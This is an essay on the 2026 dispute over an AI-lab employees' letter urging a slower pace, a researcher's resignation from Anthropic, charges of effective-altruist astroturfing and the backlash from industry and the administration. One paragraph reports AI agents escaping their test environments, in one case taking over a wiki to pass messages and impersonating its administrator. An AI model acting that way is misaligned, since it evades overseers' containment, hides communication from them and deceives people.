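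Some reports made the request sound stronger than it was. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, reported that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development. The letter's signatories asked only for the ability to do so, and they disagreed about whether to use it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Joshua Achiam didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive, as The Decoder reported.

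Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed parts of his account. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science. Duncan (2026) writes in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* that Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than one in ten, and that more than two dozen members of Congress said something had to be done.

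Doubts about Coxon's motives appeared almost as quickly. Elon Musk called the affair a "psy-op". On 10 September, Stauffer (2026) pointed out in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, a post on a conservative legal blog, that the warnings had coincided with a push for new regulations.

By mid-September Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman also called for slowing down, and so did Musk, despite his remark about Coxon.

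President Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, on 14 September that robots would not be taking over and that "the whole thing is a hoax", Scribner reported. He also compared fears of AI to the Russia investigation and his impeachments in comments online. A Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, a senior defence official, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Gold (2026) reported on 17 September, in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

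The following week, a memo attacking the movement circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo also listed abortion, veganism and legal protections for "digital minds", without directly tying any of them to Amodei, its main target.

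The adviser named Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who had "built" the movement's network. This exaggerates the role of Amodei, who was an early supporter but has told interviewers he is not a member. Amanda Askell, who has long been involved in the movement, said effective altruism was "not a theme" of Anthropic.

The administration had its own reasons to resist a slowdown. It feared losing ground to China, and Forlini adds that slower AI development could have hurt a stock market that AI shares had lifted. It was also easier to attack an unfamiliar movement than to explain why the heads of several AI companies were wrong about AI.

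### The links behind the letter

On 29 October the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published an investigation in which Wang (2026) accused effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to build support for a slowdown. Wang argues that they used the cyberattack, the letter and Coxon's resignation to gain influence over AI policy, but he doesn't claim that they staged the attack.

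Much of his evidence concerns two nonprofits that helped organise the letter, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards. Encode AI, formerly Encode Justice, had sponsored California's SB 1047. Page Hedley and Steven Adler lead Guidelight. Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI, had made a similar case about Coxon six weeks earlier. The table lists by kind the links that the two men cite.

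| Kind of link | What the accusers cite | Their evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational support | Guidelight and Encode helped organise the letter | The organisers' own statement, which Wang quotes |
| Shared funding | Encode received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Encode's website |
| Shared funding | Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving | The institute's transparency page |
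| Shared funding | Good Ventures gave Coxon a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 | A conservative research group's reading of the foundation's filings |
| Past employment | Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, an EA grantmaker, from 2024 to 2025 | His LinkedIn profile |
| Past employment | Adler worked at the Roots of Progress Institute | None cited |
| Past fellowship | Coxon spent time in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college that reportedly took money from two EA funds | Online reports |
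| Acquaintance | Hedley has had an account on the movement's forum since 2015 and spoke at its 2016 conference | The forum |
| Acquaintance | Adler gave money to a political committee that Anthropic indirectly funds | Federal election records |

The first link matters most because it concerns the letter itself, but the organisers had announced it. They said the letter had "organizational support from two independent nonprofits", and The Decoder reported the nonprofits' names. "Independent" was accurate if it meant independent of the AI companies, though readers might have thought it meant the nonprofits had no stake in the debate. Encode also published its funders, which is how Wang found them.

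Given Hedley's history, a reporter could fairly call him an effective altruist, or at least a longstanding participant in the movement. Some of the other links Wang draws are much weaker. He notes that Longview received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but FTX collapsed in 2022 and Hedley became a director two years later. The Roots of Progress Institute promotes technological and industrial progress, so a link to it is weak evidence of a plot to slow technology down. Adler's donation shows only that he and Anthropic favoured some of the same candidates.

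This method could connect almost anyone in a small field. Joe Lonsdale, a donor to the industry super PAC Leading the Future, edited the Stanford Review as a student. He later co-founded Palantir with Peter Thiel, who had co-founded the newspaper. By Wang's standard, those ties would make his own article part of the industry's campaign. That would be unfair without evidence that Lonsdale or Thiel was involved in the article, and Hedley and Adler deserve the same fairness.

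Wang also points to political donations. Anthropic ranks second among the sources of campaign money for Ted Lieu and first for Jay Obernolte, the two congressmen who introduced AI bills on 23 July. The rankings are weaker evidence than they appear, because a company cannot legally give its own money to a federal candidate, and they instead combine gifts from employees and from any political committee the company runs. Lieu said openly that he was responding to the cyberattack. Obernolte's text began as a discussion draft on 4 June, so the attack can't be the reason he wrote it.

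The signatories are the biggest problem for Wang's account. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Meta has backed super PACs that call the AI safety community "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies. Two small nonprofits may have persuaded some of these people to sign but had no power to make them do so.

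The timing could support either side. The letter appeared one week after the cyberattack was disclosed. Collecting more than 1,100 signatures from rival companies in a week would have been very fast, so the organisers may well have started earlier. That would make the letter more planned than it looked, but it would also mean they hadn't written it to exploit the attack, which the text doesn't mention. Dated drafts and emails would show when the work began, who wrote the request and whether either nonprofit changed it.

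"Organisational support" could mean anything from checking signatures to choosing every word, so the phrase by itself doesn't show how much Guidelight did. If Guidelight only confirmed that signatories worked at the companies they named, its staff's history would hardly matter. Its role would matter much more if it drafted the letter and chose "pacing" over "pausing" after testing both words on voters, though the signatories would still have read what they signed.

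### Jacob Coxon and his publicity

Goertzel is probably right that Coxon feared AI long before he worked on it. *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that he was still at school when he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that argued AI could threaten human survival. The news stories about a programmer alarmed by his own work therefore left out an important part of his history. But a former colleague described him to the Wall Street Journal as a "normal researcher" who saw the risks much as his peers did, and his work may have given him more reason for the fear he already had.

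The scholarship is weak evidence of a plan. Goertzel himself calls the exact figure "online gossip", and even if it is right, Coxon received about $20,000 four years before he resigned. He gave up far more prospective wealth when he left Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he quit two months before any of his shares vested and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This answers the suspicion that he was advertising Anthropic's technology. He may still have had other ambitions, and he told TIME that he hoped to do public work like the AI Futures Project's.

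Goertzel thinks Coxon followed the "playbook" of 80,000 Hours, which has long advised people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. The charity has given this advice publicly to thousands of readers, and following it doesn't mean taking orders from the charity.

Coxon's post also doesn't look like part of a campaign for legislation. Fortune (2026) complained that he never explained what should be done and that he appealed mainly to other researchers. A lobbying group trying to pass a bill would surely have mentioned the bill, or at least asked readers to call Congress. Other people made that request afterwards.

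The news site Pirate Wires made a more serious accusation on 24 September. Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation, but the site's summary, reposted as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026), cited sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm for many prominent AI safety advocates, was booking his interviews. One source also said the firm had arranged interviews for Nate Soares in advance, at times that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

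The second of these claims matters much more than the first. Someone whose post has reached 100 million people may need help answering journalists, and hiring a publicist the next morning would be unremarkable. Booking Soares beforehand would mean that the firm knew what was coming and had prepared to use it. If Coxon knew about that when he denied having help, he misled the public, and this would be a clear case of undisclosed affiliation. But he could also have made the denial truthfully and hired the firm later. The evidence comes from unnamed sources, so the claims are best checked against the firm's contract with Coxon, if it has one, and the dated invitations for Soares.

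Even a publicist's careful preparation can't explain most of the attention. Fortune (2026) reports that at least four people in more senior roles had given similar warnings since 2023. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which criticised the company's safety culture, drew only about 6 million views. The movement already had money, friendly journalists and media advisers by then. If it could make any resignation famous, it had good reason to do so for Leike, who had run a major safety team.

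By the time Coxon resigned, there had been three major cases in recent months of AI agents escaping their test environments, by Moody's (2026) count. OpenAI had disclosed one of them days before. Its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board while solving tasks, and imitated one of the wiki's administrators. OpenAI seems to have known for months. Coxon's warning therefore reached people who had just read about the sort of behaviour he feared. Colleagues who could have contradicted him also agreed with him.

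Groups outside the movement also responded. Public Citizen's *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch* cited the resignation as further evidence that AI companies lacked adequate safeguards. Public Citizen is a consumer organisation that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, long before effective altruism existed, and it had criticised technology companies for years independently of the movement.

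Duncan is harshly critical of the people around AI safety, but he thinks it is wrong to picture "a secret society coordinating over dinner". He describes a social scene held together by friendships, romances and shared funders. His account fits the evidence better than the premeditated plan Wang describes. But people in such a scene can still promote each other's work and overlook each other's mistakes without anyone telling them to.

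### Humans First

Critics have a better case against Humans First, a group that wants ordinary people to have more say over AI and has courted conservatives. It calls itself a "nonpartisan social movement" and holds town halls. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses effective altruists of building it as a fake grassroots movement to "infiltrate the right".

According to The Dossier, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated the group in California while working at the Center for AI Safety, and set up a companion lobbying organisation two months later. Neither man appears on the group's website. Most people in its early Instagram posts worked for organisations close to the movement. Joe Allen, an associate of the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, co-founded the group, though it now calls him a senior fellow.

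If that account is right, Humans First should have named its founders and their employer. Someone who comes to a town hall because a group promises to speak for "everyday people" would want to know that professional AI safety advocates started the group. The omission fits the charge of undisclosed affiliation better than the employees' letter does, since the letter's organisers at least named the groups that helped them.

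The Dossier's evidence on funding is much weaker. It reports that Coefficient Giving has given the Center more than $12 million, but it gives no figure for Humans First's income and names none of its donors. Funding the Center is not the same as funding a group its employees started, but if Zhang and Agarwal built Humans First during working hours, the Center's donors did help pay for it. The group could settle this by publishing its first-year budget and saying which organisation paid its founders. The "EA" in the headline is also awkward, because the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, is now one of effective altruism's fiercest critics.

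The Center for AI Safety was open about its interest in grassroots work. When it hired John Sherman as director of public engagement in 2025, it announced that he would work on "strategic influencer collaborations" and "grassroots community engagement". Sherman said in the same announcement that everyone needed to know the "brutal truth" about extinction. This is strong evidence that the Center, at least, wasn't hiding its reason. It is a weaker defence of Humans First, since few people at a town hall would have read a press release about another organisation's staff.

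The Dossier offers reasonable evidence that professionals started Humans First and that the group presented itself as a popular movement. It does not show the central funding that would make this astroturfing, and it includes no reply from the group. It also does not support its claim that Humans First is a "censorship vehicle", because it quotes no bill or statement from the group that would restrict political speech.

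The Dossier also describes how the Future of Life Institute recruited conservatives for a wider coalition. Its president, Max Tegmark, invited Allen to a private meeting in Manhattan and then to a conference in New Orleans in January 2026, where about 90 political and civic leaders met to produce the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it, and so did the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of trade unions, and the Progressive Democrats of America.

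Someone clearly coordinated that declaration, but its signatories knew what they were signing and used their own names. The Dossier concedes that Bannon and Beck may sincerely distrust AI, after years of worrying about what Silicon Valley's elites intend for the human race. It says the coalition's organisers "didn't build these views. They harvested them." Every successful coalition draws on views that people already hold. The method would be dishonest only if the organisers had misled Bannon or Beck about how the declaration would be used, and The Dossier reports no such complaint from either man.

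### The backlash

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published on 25 September in the Substack newsletter Model Republic, Tyler Johnston argued that industry insiders and political groups had promoted much of the criticism of AI safety advocates. Johnston founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors whether AI companies keep their promises.

Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts spreading the criticism. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. One dismissed effective altruism as a "doomer cult", and another tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised METR or argued that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. He plotted how often the accounts used each argument each day. All nine had appeared before Coxon resigned, but the use of each rose sharply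 just afterwards. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay explains the sudden interest in METR.

Many of the busiest accounts had open connections to politics or the industry. They included the White House, the super PAC Leading the Future, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which is one of its funders, and Innovation Council Action, another industry-linked advocacy group. The *All-In* podcast has ties to both Innovation Council Action and the White House. Johnston also named Alliance for the Future, an anti-regulation group that he describes as funded by "dark money", or money from undisclosed donors.

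His study shows that these accounts were prominent, but not that they caused the backlash. Because he looked for accounts that were promoting the criticism instead of sampling posts at random, he can't show what share of the criticism on X came from people with industry ties. He acknowledges that heavy posters such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams had no known ties to the industry, and that a few critics on the left dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

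The sudden rise in posts is equally ambiguous. A post that more than 100 million people see will provoke critics whether or not anyone organises them. Johnston could test for coordination by checking whether supposedly separate accounts used the same unusual phrases within minutes of each other, and whether advocates of regulation did the same on those days. Payments or shared drafts would be stronger evidence. A marketing agency working for Leading the Future's advocacy arm did offer influencers money for videos about Chinese AI, but those offers concerned a different message and don't prove that anyone paid for the attacks on Coxon.

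Official accounts raise less suspicion than secretly paid ones. When Leading the Future criticises "doomers" under its own name, anyone can look up at least some of its funders. A commentator who takes money to say the same thing without disclosing it deceives his audience. Johnston wrongly groups both kinds of account, along with others whose links to the industry he calls uncertain, in one "overlapping web". Wang makes a similar mistake with the people behind the letter.

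Johnston also has a side in this dispute. He accepts that many well-funded groups are trying to reach the public with their message about AI risk, and that powerful interests deserve scepticism. His own organisation's donors deserve the same scrutiny he gives Leading the Future's, especially if they also support the advocates he is defending. His readers should be able to find the donors' names as easily as the names of the accounts in his charts.

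Much of the backlash would probably have happened without a new campaign, because the critics already had their arguments and Coxon gave them a reason to repeat them at the same time. David Sacks had attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November 2025, as Fortune reported, ten months before Coxon resigned. By April 2026, industry super PACs were calling their opponents doomers and accusing them of helping Anthropic.

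### The same standard for both sides

The table asks the same questions about each campaign.

| Campaign | What people coordinated | What they disclosed | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Two nonprofits helped employees of rival companies sign one letter | The names of both nonprofits | Probably something like it, since company leaders were already discussing a slowdown |
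| Coxon's resignation | Possibly the interviews around it | His fears, his lost shares and his plans, but no publicist | Probably the resignation, and much of the attention |
| Humans First | Staff of the Center for AI Safety reportedly set up the group and its lobbying arm | Not its founders, according to The Dossier | Conservative unease about AI, yes, but not this group |
| The administration's attacks | Officials repeated one theme, and an outside adviser wrote a memo | The public posts, but not the memo | Opposition to a slowdown, yes, but perhaps not the focus on effective altruism |
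| The backlash on X | Unproven, beyond what each group posted itself | Official accounts were open, but some donors remain hidden | Much of it, since the arguments were months old |

The clearest coordinated message came from the government. That is normal, since administrations routinely agree on a theme and repeat it, and officials made most of these attacks publicly, under their own names. The memo is different because an outside adviser wrote it for people in the White House, and it became public only when Axios obtained a copy. Axios didn't name the adviser. If he also works for an AI company or a super PAC, the public has at least as much interest in knowing that as in knowing who booked Coxon's interviews.

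The administration also had much more power than the people it attacked. A publicist can get an advocate onto television, but a president can revoke an executive order, cancel a contract or threaten to veto a bill. Curi and Caputo reported that the attacks were a worrying sign for investors as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. A secret campaign against a company would therefore matter more coming from the White House than from a nonprofit. The memo proves only that one adviser wanted such a campaign and that people in the White House read his case for it.
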